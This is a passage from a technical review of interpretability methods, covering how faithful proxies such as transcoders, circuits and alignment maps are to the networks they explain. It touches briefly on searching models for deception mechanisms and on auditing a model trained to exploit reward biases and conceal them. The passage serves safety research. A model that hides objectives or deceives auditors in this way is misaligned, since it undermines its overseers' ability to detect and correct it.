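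Šekrst and Geld propose using this procedure as a general check. Researchers would edit a characterising claim and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the claim. If it does, they would add the difference between the two reconstructions to the target's activations and compare the target's behaviour with what the claim predicts. This would filter out some unsupported claims, but passing it wouldn't prove much. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "even numbers are rewarded" to "penalized", the model's choices changed too, but Šekrst and Geld point out that the added vector may have worked like a new instruction in the prompt. The same objection applies to their own check, so it needs predictions that distinguish the claim from other accounts of the same state.

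### When the proxy contains no sign of a mechanism

Most of the errors so far have involved extra mechanisms in the proxy. In Olah's toy, for example, the transcoder memorised an input that the target hadn't. The Boolean toy also contains the opposite error, a missing mechanism. The cross-layer transcoder had no active features in the second layer, although the target couldn't compute its answer without the neuron there.

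The second kind of error matters most when researchers look for something dangerous. Barez and colleagues consider a team that searches a proxy for a deception mechanism and finds none. The team can't conclude that the target has no such mechanism, because the target may produce the same outputs in a different way.

An incomplete search can also miss the mechanism. If the analysis covered 30% of the computation, the mechanism could be in the other 70%. Researchers who examine only the 1,000 features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour might miss a feature with a harmless label that contributes to deception. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state what they covered, for instance that they found no deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores.

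How much a negative result should reassure us depends on how often the method would find the mechanism if it were there. Suppose we initially think there is a 10% chance that the target has a mechanism for deception. Suppose also that our method would detect it 60% of the time and never gives a false alarm. If we find nothing, the probability falls to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.4}{0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.9} \approx 4\%$$

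With a detection rate of 95%, it would fall to about 0.6%.

Researchers can estimate a detection rate by training models to have a hidden objective and checking how often the method finds it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a model trained to exploit biases in its reward and to conceal this. An automated auditor with access to the activation descriptions identified the cause without seeing the training data. But Šekrst and Geld object that a model in ordinary use has no planted objective to check against. A detection rate measured on planted objectives may overstate how often the method finds objectives that a model acquires by accident.

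One way Barez and colleagues suggest to make proxies more trustworthy is to treat the proxy as a causal abstraction of the target, with the proxy's features as its variables, and test it with interchange interventions. The proxy could also be trained on these interventions. In the Boolean toy, we could run the target on (1, −1, 1, −1) and copy in $e$ from a run on (1, 1, 1, −1), where it is zero. The target's $i$ becomes 0. A proxy that computes $i$ directly from the inputs would still return 1, so training would penalise it. This would take more compute than ordinary training because the target has to run again for each intervention, and it would cover only the kinds of intervention that researchers include.

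The other suggestion is a theoretical upper limit on how much the proxy's internal computations can differ from the target's, given how well the proxy reconstructs the target's activations. Such a limit would be valuable for negative results, but to be useful it would need a further assumption, such as a cap on how many layers a feature can skip. Reconstruction alone isn't enough, because the cross-layer transcoder in the Boolean toy model reconstructed both layers perfectly on every possible input and still left out the second step.

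## Can several incompatible proxies fit the same target?

The cross-layer transcoder in the Boolean toy model reproduced both layers perfectly. A copy of the target's own five neurons would have done the same, so we can't use reconstruction error to determine which of the two describes the target. Statisticians would call this a failure of *identifiability*. A statistical model is identifiable if different parameter settings always predict different data, so that enough data would single out one setting.

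*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the idea of identifiability to explanations. Once researchers have fixed their questions, the proxies they allow and their error measure, the task is identifiable if exactly one proxy has the lowest risk. Proxies that differ only in harmless ways, such as by a rotation of the coordinates that describe the activations, count as one. If two distinct proxies tie for the lowest risk, more data won't separate them, because it only makes the estimates of their risk more precise.

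### Too little evidence or too many pathways

Identifiability can fail through *underspecification*, where the evidence is too weak to choose between proxies. For example, we can't tell Proxy 1 from Proxy 2 from outputs alone, even if the network uses only one of them. Identifiability can also fail through *overdetermination*, where the target contains several pathways that would each produce the behaviour alone. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small suggest that this occurs in real language models.

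*The Dead Salmons* gives a small example of overdetermination. A network has one input $X$, which is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, $A$ and $B$, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1, so the output always equals $X$. There are four possible circuits, and for each one we set any node outside it to 0.

| | Normal output | Output with $A$ set to 1 | Output with $B$ set to 1 |
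|---|---|---|---|
| Network | $X$ | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with $A$ only | $X$ | 1 | $X$ |
| Circuit with $B$ only | $X$ | $X$ | 1 |
| Circuit with both | $X$ | 1 | 1 |
| Empty circuit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On normal inputs, the circuit with only $A$, the circuit with only $B$, and the circuit with both nodes all fit the network perfectly. Choosing the smallest circuit makes things worse, because it eliminates the one with both nodes and leaves a tie between the other two. $A$ and $B$ are interchangeable, so no rule that treats them alike can break the tie.

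Interventions distinguish the two circuits. If we set $A$ to 1 when $X$ is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only $B$ still outputs 0. Setting $B$ to 1 rules out the circuit with only $A$ in the same way. The completeness test of Wang and colleagues would also rule out both circuits. We know which interventions to try here because we can see both pathways. In a large network, a backup pathway may be active only in some contexts, and researchers may not know it exists.

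### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues investigated how common such ties are, using trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. They counted 56 formulas for XOR that a network of this depth could implement. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1, while another checks for "$a$ but not $b$" or "$b$ but not $a$".

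They first looked for circuits by removing every possible combination of neurons and connections and running what was left as a separate network. Of these circuits, 85 computed XOR perfectly.

They then tried to label each neuron in these circuits with a logic gate. A neuron can fit more than one label. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are 1. The neuron computes OR if we count activations above 0.25 as "on", and AND if we raise the threshold to 0.75. Both labels are acceptable as long as we can label the later neurons consistently. Each circuit had about 536 consistent sets of labels on average, for a total of 45,543 interpretations.

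The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two XOR algorithms and searching for groups of neurons that could hold the algorithms' intermediate values. They tested the candidate mappings with interchange interventions and found 159 with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm, so neither the algorithm nor its location in the network was unique.

Larger networks had more explanations. With two neurons in each hidden layer, the median network had 38 interpretations of circuits and 8 perfect mappings. With five neurons, the medians were 910,000 and 3,700. The medians exclude networks for which the search found nothing, but they are also undercounts, because the researchers searched only the sparser circuits. No network had exactly one interpretation of a circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping.

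Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, possibly because a network with more to compute has fewer spare neurons. A language model has far more neurons than these networks but also far more to compute, so we can't simply extrapolate from either trend. A larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, but those layers had only three neurons each, so this is weak evidence about larger networks.

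The totals probably overstate how much the explanations disagree. Two circuits count as different even if they differ by only one connection, and some of the 85 might fail a completeness test. The choice of Boolean labels also creates some of the ambiguity. The neuron in our example computes $(a + b)/2$, which AND and OR both roughly describe. The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss because they passed a causal test.

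Testing the circuits on more inputs doesn't necessarily identify the best one. In a later experiment, researchers trained an XOR network with only two neurons in each hidden layer and again found several circuits that were right on all four standard inputs, some with the same number of connections. They then added noise to the inputs and also scaled them up, for example from (0, 1) to (0, 10), where the answer should still be 1. The two best circuits remained hard to separate. One seemed to follow the network's raw output less closely on one of the inputs, yet its final answers agreed with the network's more often. In a second network, trained with almost no noise, one circuit did better on noisy inputs and another on scaled-up inputs.

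### How to match any network to any algorithm

Interchange interventions could separate Proxy 1 from Proxy 2 because we assumed that a variable such as $a + b$ had a fairly simple location. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that the test loses its force if we drop this assumption. For any network and any algorithm that solve the same task, there is an alignment map that makes every interchange intervention come out exactly as the algorithm predicts. The map has to be invertible and to treat each layer separately, but it can otherwise be as complicated as we like. The proof makes five assumptions:

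- We could number all the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for text and digital images.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- At every layer, some choice of activations would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each of the algorithm's variables a place, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
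- The network gets the task right on every input.

The paper proves that a randomly initialised transformer almost surely loses no information if its numbers have unlimited precision. It acknowledges that some networks lose information and that others can't produce every output.

We can see how the proof works with the three-digit network. Suppose the network really computes $b + c$ first, and we want to make it look as if it computes $a + b$. We use the alignment map to rewrite a layer's activations as new coordinates. We assign $z_1$ to the partial sum $s = a + b$ and leave $z_2$ unassigned. Then we build the map like this:

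1. Make each coordinate identify the entire input. On (1, 2, 3), for instance, both coordinates could be 0.123. We can now find $s = 3$ by looking up 0.123 in a table.
2. Consider a swap with (4, 5, 9) as the source. The swap changes $z_1$ to 0.459 and leaves $z_2$ at 0.123. No ordinary run produces this pair, so we can choose which activations it stands for.
3. Work out what Proxy 1 predicts. It takes $s = 9$ from the source and $c = 3$ from the base, and outputs 12. So we let the pair stand for some activations that make the rest of the network output 12.
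4. Do the same for every other mixed pair, giving each its own activations, and then for every other layer. There are always enough unused activations because the mixed pairs can be numbered and the real numbers can't.

The swap now produces 12, as Proxy 1 predicts. But we did the addition ourselves when we built the map, and the network only turned the activations we chose into an output.

The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that training can find it. To test this, the researchers trained invertible neural networks as maps, starting with hierarchical equality, the task of checking whether two pairs of objects both match or both don't. With linear maps, accuracy for the natural algorithm dropped in the third layer, which suggested that the network no longer stored the intermediate answers in an accessible form. With the invertible neural networks, accuracy was close to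 perfect in every layer, which removed this apparent evidence about where the answers were stored.

The most flexible maps also reached over 80% accuracy on a randomly initialised network, where guessing would give about 50%. This network can't do the task, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

A test on language models had an even more extreme result. The researchers tried to align Pythia models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, to an algorithm for the IOI task. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names occur in the order "A, B, A, B" or "A, B, B, A". The flexible maps reached 100% on randomly initialised models of every size.

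The flexible maps sometimes failed. Accuracy stayed at about 50% for an algorithm that stores the first object in the equality task, perhaps because the maps still weren't flexible enough. In the IOI task, accuracy was low when the test prompts used names that were absent from training. A map that has memorised particular names can therefore score well on new prompts that reuse those names, so researchers should hold out names as well as prompts.

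### Are linear maps the answer?

Distributed alignment search allows only linear maps, which can't carry out the construction above. The results for the largest Pythia model support this restriction, because a useful measure of what a network has learned should rise as the network learns. The model began to learn the IOI task after about 3,000 training steps. The linear map's accuracy followed a similar course and approached 100% only in the fully trained model, whereas the most flexible map was nearly perfect from the start.

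However, a network is made of nonlinear steps, so there is no obvious reason for it to store everything linearly. Recurrent networks with onion representations are one known case of nonlinear storage. Other possible cases are less clear. For example, language models seem to arrange the days of the week in a circle, but a circle fits in a plane, and a linear map can copy the whole plane.

Linear maps can also perform part of the task themselves. In the Pythia experiments, they sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did. The researchers lean towards linear maps in this case but say they can't justify the preference formally. They recommend linear maps when there is independent reason to think that the relevant features are linear. Otherwise, anyone choosing a map has to balance its accuracy against its complexity, and nobody has a principled way to do so.

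The restriction seems like a reasonable assumption about the target, provided researchers check how well the same kind of map performs on networks that haven't learned the task. But it doesn't guarantee a unique answer. Méloux and colleagues placed each variable in a group of whole neurons, a stricter rule about location than allowing any direction, and still found 159 mappings.

### Testing a method on a network with nothing to find

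A *null model* is a system that we know lacks the mechanism in question. The usual choice is a network with the target's architecture and random weights. If a method finds an equally good explanation for the random network, its score on the target isn't evidence that training produced the mechanism.

*The Dead Salmons* turns this comparison into a statistical test. Researchers apply the method to the target and get a score $T$, such as probe accuracy. They then apply it to $B$ null models and get scores $T_1, \dots, T_B$. The $p$-value is

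$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null scores} \ge T}{B + 1}$$

If 3 of 100 random networks score at least as high as the target, $p = 4/101 \approx 0.04$. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible $p$ is $1/21 \approx 0.048$, so 20 are enough for a test at the usual 5% level. With the flexible maps for the IOI task, every random network scores 100%, so no target can score higher and $p = 1$.

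To reproduce the dead salmon result, the researchers randomised the weights of BERT, a language model from Google. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and measured correlations between its activations and whether each review was positive. Several correlations were statistically significant at the usual 5% level. About 5 in 100 tests will be significant by chance when there is nothing to find, so this is an ordinary error that a standard correction for the number of tests would remove. But a probe on the random network's activations also predicted the reviews' sentiment better than chance.

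A probe can work even on a random network, because the network still gives each word its own vector and the probe can learn which words tend to appear in positive reviews. The researchers then compared the trained BERT with 100 randomised copies, using 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained model were much more accurate than guessing, but they weren't significantly more accurate than probes on the random copies at any layer. The trained model's advantage grew in the later layers, so a larger test might find a significant difference.

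When the probes predicted parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies. The other layers may still contain this information, because much of it is already in the words and survives a pass through random layers. The test therefore measures what the trained layers add to the input.

Comparisons with different null models test different claims. To test whether a Pythia model represents geography, researchers kept its trained word vectors and randomised the layers after them. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates of places, which fell to about 38% after the random layers. By the end of the network, the trained layers did significantly better than the random ones, which is evidence that the trained layers preserve or add geographical structure.

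*The Dead Salmons* cites a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in randomly initialised transformers. A random network's activations still reflect patterns in the text, and a sparse autoencoder may pick up some of them. Readable features are therefore weak evidence of a learned mechanism unless researchers compare them with features from a random network.

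A null model can't help us choose between equally good explanations, though. In the network with two pathways, the circuit with $A$ and the circuit with $B$ would both do much better than circuits in random networks.

### When two networks share an interpretation

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to determine whether two networks work in the same way without choosing a single explanation, even if nobody can say what that way is. If a small model had the same interpretation as a large one, researchers could study the small one and apply the results to both.

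They call an interpretation faithful if it is a causal abstraction of a circuit in the network and its outputs differ from the circuit's by at most $\eta$ on the task. This is a weak requirement, because a circuit always counts as a faithful interpretation of itself. An *implementation* of an interpretation is any setting of the weights for which the interpretation is faithful, given the alignment maps we allow.

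Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. In practice the sets may only be close, so Sun and Toneva measure the distance between them. For finite sets $S_1$ and $S_2$, this is

$$\max\Big(\max_{F \in S_1}\min_{G \in S_2} d(F, G),\; \max_{G \in S_2}\min_{F \in S_1} d(F, G)\Big)$$

where $d$ measures how different two implementations are. We take each implementation in one set, find the closest one in the other, and report the largest of these distances. If the implementations were points on a line, with {0, 1} in one set and {0, 3} in the other, the distance would be 2, because 3 is 2 away from its closest match. The choice of alignment maps matters here as well. If we allowed every map, almost any network would implement any interpretation, and the comparison would be empty.

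Nobody can list all the implementations, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from samples. They create variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit. They then check whether a variant's activations are more similar to those of another variant of the same network than to those of the other network. If the networks share an interpretation, the answer should be "yes" about half the time. With $s$ "yes" answers in $2n$ comparisons, the score is

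$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

For $n = 10$, 10 "yes" answers out of 20 give a congruity of 1, 14 give 0.6, and 20 give 0.

They first tested the method on networks with known algorithms. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10. They wrote six programs, four that sort the list and two that count, and generated 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same program. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the score also reflected how closely the programs were related.

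They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the IOI task, for which earlier research had found different circuits in the two families. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier research, but it is weaker evidence than the test with known programs, because the families also differ in training data and architecture, which could affect how similar their activations are. The method also depends on having the right circuit, because it treats everything outside the circuit as safe to change. If researchers have missed a backup pathway, the variants may not share the original network's interpretation.

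### Is there one right proxy?

*Mechanistic realists* think a network implements a particular algorithm and that interpretability aims to discover it. *Pragmatists* judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict or control the network, so they can accept several explanations at once. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists already accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which use different basic quantities but make the same predictions.

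The same difference underlies a dispute about distributed alignment search. Critics showed that its interventions can change a network's output by activating a dormant pathway, one the network doesn't normally use, so the resulting explanation misrepresents the mechanism. Defenders replied, among other things, that the explanation still lets researchers predict and manipulate the network. Both claims can be true, and whether the pathway is a problem depends on whether we want to know how the network normally works or how to change its output.

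But pragmatists can't ignore identifiability. In the network with two pathways, any of the three perfect circuits is good enough to predict normal outputs. But if we used the circuit with only $A$ to stop the network from outputting 1, we would set $A$ to 0, which won't work because $B$ still carries the signal. *The Dead Salmons* takes a pragmatic position and makes a similar point about null models, which is that an explanation can look useful on a benchmark even when one from a random network would do just as well.

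Realists need identifiability to find the true algorithm, but finding several proxies that fit doesn't refute realism. The two-pathway network has a definite mechanism that contains both pathways. A realist can also say that the neuron with activations 0, 0.5 and 1 computes neither AND nor OR, and that Boolean circuits are too coarse to describe it. A tie would be harder for realists to explain if it remained after researchers had used a suitable class of proxies and every intervention they could think of. Experiments so far haven't established that such ties exist in language models.

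### Shrinking the set of proxies or reporting all of it

When ties come from redundant pathways, the main remedy is to ask more questions, especially about interventions. If at least one proxy answers every question perfectly, adding questions can shrink the set of perfect proxies but never enlarge it, so researchers can't make a task identifiable by dropping questions. But richer questions require more data, and several algorithms may still answer them all perfectly. Méloux and colleagues also suggest requiring researchers to account for everything an explanation leaves out. The circuit with only $A$ would then fail because it omits $B$ without justification.

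When proxies tie because the evidence is weak, researchers can instead consider fewer proxies, for example by allowing only linear maps or limiting the size of a probe. This works if the restriction reflects something true about the target; otherwise it may exclude the right proxy and leave a single wrong one. Preferring simple proxies carries the same risk, as the two-pathway network shows.

If several proxies still fit equally well, *The Dead Salmons* recommends reporting all of them. One way to do this is to assign each proxy a probability and update it as evidence arrives. Suppose we start with a probability of 1/3 each for the circuit with only $A$, the circuit with only $B$ and the circuit with both. Normal outputs don't change these probabilities. Once we set $A$ to 1 on an input of 0 and see the network output 1, we rule out the circuit with only $B$, and the other two rise to 1/2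 each. The matching test on $B$ then rules out the circuit with only $A$, which leaves the circuit with both.

Nobody can list every proxy that fits a language model, but researchers can sample some by repeating a search with different random seeds, as in the pruning runs on the pronoun task. The circuits found in those runs followed two different rules, and a report that gave both would have let readers design a test to choose between them.

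## Does a proxy stay faithful on inputs where it was not tested?

Some of the pruned circuits for the pronoun task worked only on prompts like the ones used to find them. A claim that a proxy is faithful therefore has to specify which inputs it covers. If $D(x)$ is the proxy's error on an input $x$, we can hold the proxy to any of these standards:

| Standard | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| Average agreement on familiar inputs | $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[D(x)]$ is small, where $P$ is the distribution used to build or test the proxy |
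| Agreement under a shift of distribution | $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[D(x)]$ is small for a different distribution $Q$ |
| A guarantee over a set $S$ | $D(x) \le \delta$ for every $x$ in $S$ |

Suppose a proxy matches its target except on one rare kind of input, where its error is 100. If 1 in 10,000 familiar inputs is of this kind, the average error is only 0.01. If a new use of the target makes such inputs 100 times as common, the average error rises to 1. If $S$ contains any of these inputs, no guarantee with $\delta$ below 100 is possible.

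A guarantee doesn't cover inputs outside $S$. For instance, the one-step proxy for the Boolean toy is exact only within one range of inputs.

### Simplified models on new kinds of input

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested proxies under distribution shift. They trained small two-layer transformers on sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten deep. The task was to predict a closing bracket at least ten positions after its opening bracket. The first layer seemed to compute the nesting depth at each position, and the second used the depth to attend to the most recent unmatched bracket.

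An attention head chooses where to attend by comparing a *query* vector from the current position with a *key* vector from each available position. Friedman and colleagues simplified this step in the second layer in three ways:

- They kept only the few directions that account for most of the variation in the keys and queries.
- They sorted the keys and queries into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster.
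- They gave all the attention to the position with the highest score.

With only four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket structures. On new structures, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Simplifying the model with clusters also led to disagreements on new structures.

The proxy that put all its attention on one position stayed faithful to the original model on new structures but not on deeper nesting, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the proxy did slightly better. Someone who relied on the proxy would have overestimated the original's accuracy on deeper nesting.

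The few directions that remained seem to capture coarse features, such as whether the depth is odd or even. That may be enough on easy inputs, but the original uses finer distinctions on harder ones. Even with eight directions, the simplified model did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded, possibly because the researchers chose the directions using training sequences, which never go that deep. More varied data might not be enough, because a network can represent an important feature weakly. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a network that computes an easy feature and a hard one. With only its two strongest directions, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four to do better than chance on the hard one.

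Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. When they simplified one head at a time, the simplified models' predictions matched the originals' less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was larger for closing brackets and repeated names than for spaces and keywords. For repeated names, simplifying one head reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on another language. This head seemed to continue repeated text, like the circuit that completes "Ada" with "Brill". Deeper nesting in Java caused no clear gap, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues to the right bracket. Because the models were small, the results don't establish how large the problem is in a modern language model.

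Later work has tried to predict behaviour on new inputs directly. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of transformers on simple tasks where several rules give the right answers on familiar inputs but different answers on new ones. They successfully predicted which rule each model would follow, using only attention patterns on familiar inputs. Yet ablations showed that such a pattern could suppress the rule it predicted, so a pattern can be a good sign of what a model will do without being the cause. This kind of prediction is also much easier to check with hundreds of comparable models than with a single large one.

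*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) uses a language model's causal mechanisms to predict whether it will answer unfamiliar inputs correctly. Researchers first identify the mechanism the model uses when it answers familiar inputs correctly. They then check whether the model uses the same mechanism on a new input, and if so, they predict a correct answer. The paper compares two such methods with existing ones on five tasks and concludes that causal mechanisms are robust predictors. A proxy is therefore useful even where it no longer describes the target, provided that researchers can detect that the mechanism has changed.

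### Rewording a sentence

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for the worst case instead of an average. They studied sparse autoencoders and transcoders for five families of language models. In each sentence, they picked a word with several meanings and reworded the text before it. They compared the 20 most active features on that word before and after the rewording, using the *Jaccard index*. This is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one, or $s/(40 - s)$ if the lists share $s$ features.

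The table gives the overlap in the worst layer for four of the nine sets of proxies.

| | One synonym | Synonyms throughout | Full rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 transcoder | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Qwen 1.5B autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

An index of 0.27 means that 8 or 9 of the top 20 features are shared, and 0.05 means that about two are. The GPT-2 autoencoder is an extreme case. When one word was replaced with a synonym, the other eight sets of proxies kept about 11 or more of their top 20 features, even in the worst layer. After a full rewording, they kept between about 4 and 11.

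Ladner and Althoff got these numbers by searching a box around the target's activations on the paraphrases, not by testing the paraphrases themselves. The box spans the lowest to the highest recorded value of each coordinate, and they searched it for the point that changed the top features most. If two paraphrases produce the activations (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box also contains (1, 0), which neither produces. The search may have missed a point in the box with even lower overlap, but the overlap for real paraphrases may be higher than the search found.

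This matters for their main example, a request that begins "Describe how someone could culture a sample". Several of the top eight features on the word "culture" concerned biology. The permitted rewordings include minor changes, such as "somebody" for "someone", and at one point in the resulting box none of these biological features remained in the top eight. This doesn't show that replacing "someone" with "somebody" would hide the topic from a safety auditor.

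Low overlap also doesn't prove that a proxy is unfaithful. The target itself changed its next-token prediction in 21% of the cases with one synonym, and a faithful proxy should reflect such changes. A proxy whose features never changed would have perfect overlap without explaining anything.

### Certifying the gap between proxy and target

Ladner and Althoff therefore define faithfulness by comparing the proxy with the part of the target it imitates. Let $f$ be the MLP that a transcoder replaces, or for an autoencoder the function that returns its input unchanged. The proxy $g$ is *$\delta$-equivalent* to $f$ on a box $H$ if

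$$\|f(h) - g(h)\|_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \in H$$

where $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest error in any single coordinate.

A box contains infinitely many points, so we can't test them all. A *verifier* instead calculates a range that must contain every possible error. Suppose $f(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}(h)$, $g(h) = 0.8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$, and $h$ ranges from −1 to 1. The true largest error is 0.2, at $h = 1$. Bounding the two functions separately puts $f$ between 0 and 1 and $g$ between 0 and 0.8, so their difference must lie between −0.8 and 1, which certifies $\delta = 1$.

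We get a tighter bound if we remember that both functions receive the same $h$. On this range, $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ always equals $0.5h$ plus something between 0 and 0.5. Therefore

$$f(h) - g(h) \in (0.5h + [0, 0.5]) - (0.4h + [0, 0.4]) = 0.1h + [-0.4, 0.5]$$

and the error lies between −0.5 and 0.6. We can now certify $\delta = 0.6$. This is still three times the true value, because we replaced a bent function with a straight line and a margin. The verifier in the study does the same with thousands of features at once. Its bounds are always valid but may be loose, so Ladner and Althoff also search for the largest error they can actually produce. The smallest valid $\delta$ lies between the two.

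For GPT-2, the gap was substantial in every layer and grew in later ones. The errors found by search also grew, so a loose verifier can't fully explain the increase. In layer 1, the verifier could certify the autoencoder for a $\delta$ below 1, but rewording the input changed the target's own activations by similar amounts.

They then retrained the autoencoder for layer 6 with a penalty on the size of the set of possible errors. The certified bound fell by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell from 74 to 14. But the median bound after retraining was still about 50, while the median box extended only 0.69 from its centre. In a much smaller box that extended 0.01 in each direction, retraining raised the median bound from 11 to 30. Retraining seems to have made the autoencoder less accurate near the original input while preventing much larger errors further away.

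The same calculations show which top features can't drop out anywhere in the box. Suppose we list the top two features, and their possible activations are:

| Feature | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 |
| B | 3 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 4 |

Only B can exceed A's lowest value, so A always stays in the top two. Both A and C can exceed B's lowest value, so we can't guarantee that B stays. For the GPT-2 autoencoder, Ladner and Althoff could guarantee only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features, even after retraining. The others might also stay in the top 20, because the calculation ignores any links that prevent features from reaching their extreme values together.

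Each of these certificates covers only one layer. Certifying a whole model would require every activation that one block could produce to fall inside the box certified for the next block. For GPT-2's layer 6, the current boxes are about five times too small. Researchers also build each box from a sample of paraphrases, so a new paraphrase could produce activations outside it.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

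We can also use an explanation to prove something about the target's own performance. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) does this for small transformers, with one attention head and no MLP, that find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. On average, these networks were right on 99.92% of inputs.

The explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention that a number gets by about 3.4. On (9, 10, 12, 11), the 12 gets about 71% of the attention and the 11 gets about 21%. Even in the hardest case for 12, when the other three numbers are all 11, it gets 53%. If copying were perfect and nothing else affected the output, this would prove that the network always chooses the maximum, without running it on all $64^4$ (about 17 million) inputs.

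Other parts of the network also contribute to the output. With 53% of the attention on 12 and 47% on 11, a rough calculation from average weights puts 12 about 1.5 logits ahead of 11. The last number in the sequence also affects the output directly, by about 2.5 logits on average. The network may still answer 12, but a proof that assumes the worst case for this direct effect has to count the input as a possible mistake.

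A compact proof assumes that everything the explanation leaves out takes the values that do the most damage. Gross and colleagues describe this as a form of ablation. The proof consists of a calculation on the network's weights and an argument that the result can never exceed the true accuracy. The proof's length is roughly the number of operations in the calculation.

| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
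|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the mechanism | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The network's separate paths | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | The paths and how attention and copying work | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

The cubic proof is about 4 million times shorter than brute force. Because attention takes a weighted average, the proof can certify (3, 7, 20, 5) by checking simpler sequences with the same maximum and last number, such as (3, 3, 20, 5) and (7, 7, 20, 5). The sub-cubic proof is another 16 times shorter, but it guarantees much less because it replaces more of the network with approximations.

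A good explanation should allow a shorter proof or a tighter bound. Brute force gives a perfect bound with no understanding, so we have to judge length and tightness together. The experiments give some support for this. When a version of the sub-cubic proof didn't use the fact that some components barely vary with one of their inputs, its guarantee fell to 34.9% for about the same number of operations. Gross and colleagues also compared networks using proofs that assume attention depends only on the size of each number. The bound tended to be tighter for networks where this assumption was closer to the truth. But even for the type of proof with the clearest trend, how closely the assumption held accounted for only about 41% of the variation in tightness.

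The main obstacle is small errors with no pattern that researchers can describe. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. More layers would probably make this worse. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case proofs with arguments about how errors typically combine, which would give up the strict guarantee.

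*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to grade any causal explanation, because they favor explanations that are both accurate and simple. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats formal verification as an ideal for predicting how AI systems behave, but says it is unclear how much of a real network anyone could rewrite as readable code. The networks Gross and colleagues studied are far simpler than language models, and their proofs revealed nothing new about how those networks work.

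### Guarantees for the label on a neuron

When the proxy is a label such as "this neuron detects cats", researchers usually choose the label that best matches the neuron on a sample of images. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate how far the match on the sample can be from the match on all images of the same kind. If the score is the share of images on which the neuron and the label agree, then with probability at least $1 - \alpha$, every label's score on the sample is within

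$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

of its true score. Here $n$ is the number of images and $|C|$ is the number of candidate labels. With 10,000 images, 1,000 labels and $\alpha = 0.05$, $r$ is about 0.023. The chosen label could score at most $2r$, or about 0.046, below the best one.

Another common score, *AUROC*, is the probability that the neuron is more active on a random image with the concept than on one without it. Its margin is $r$ divided by $\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$, where $\rho$ is the share of images that show the concept, so the margin is wider for rare concepts. For a concept in 1 of 1,000 images, the margin in our example rises to about 0.73, which is too wide to be useful for a score between 0 and 1.

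The agreement score keeps its small margin of error for rare concepts, but a wrong label can still score high. If a neuron is active on 5% of images, an unrelated concept that occurs in 0.1% of them agrees with it about 95% of the time, because the neuron is usually inactive and the concept is usually absent.

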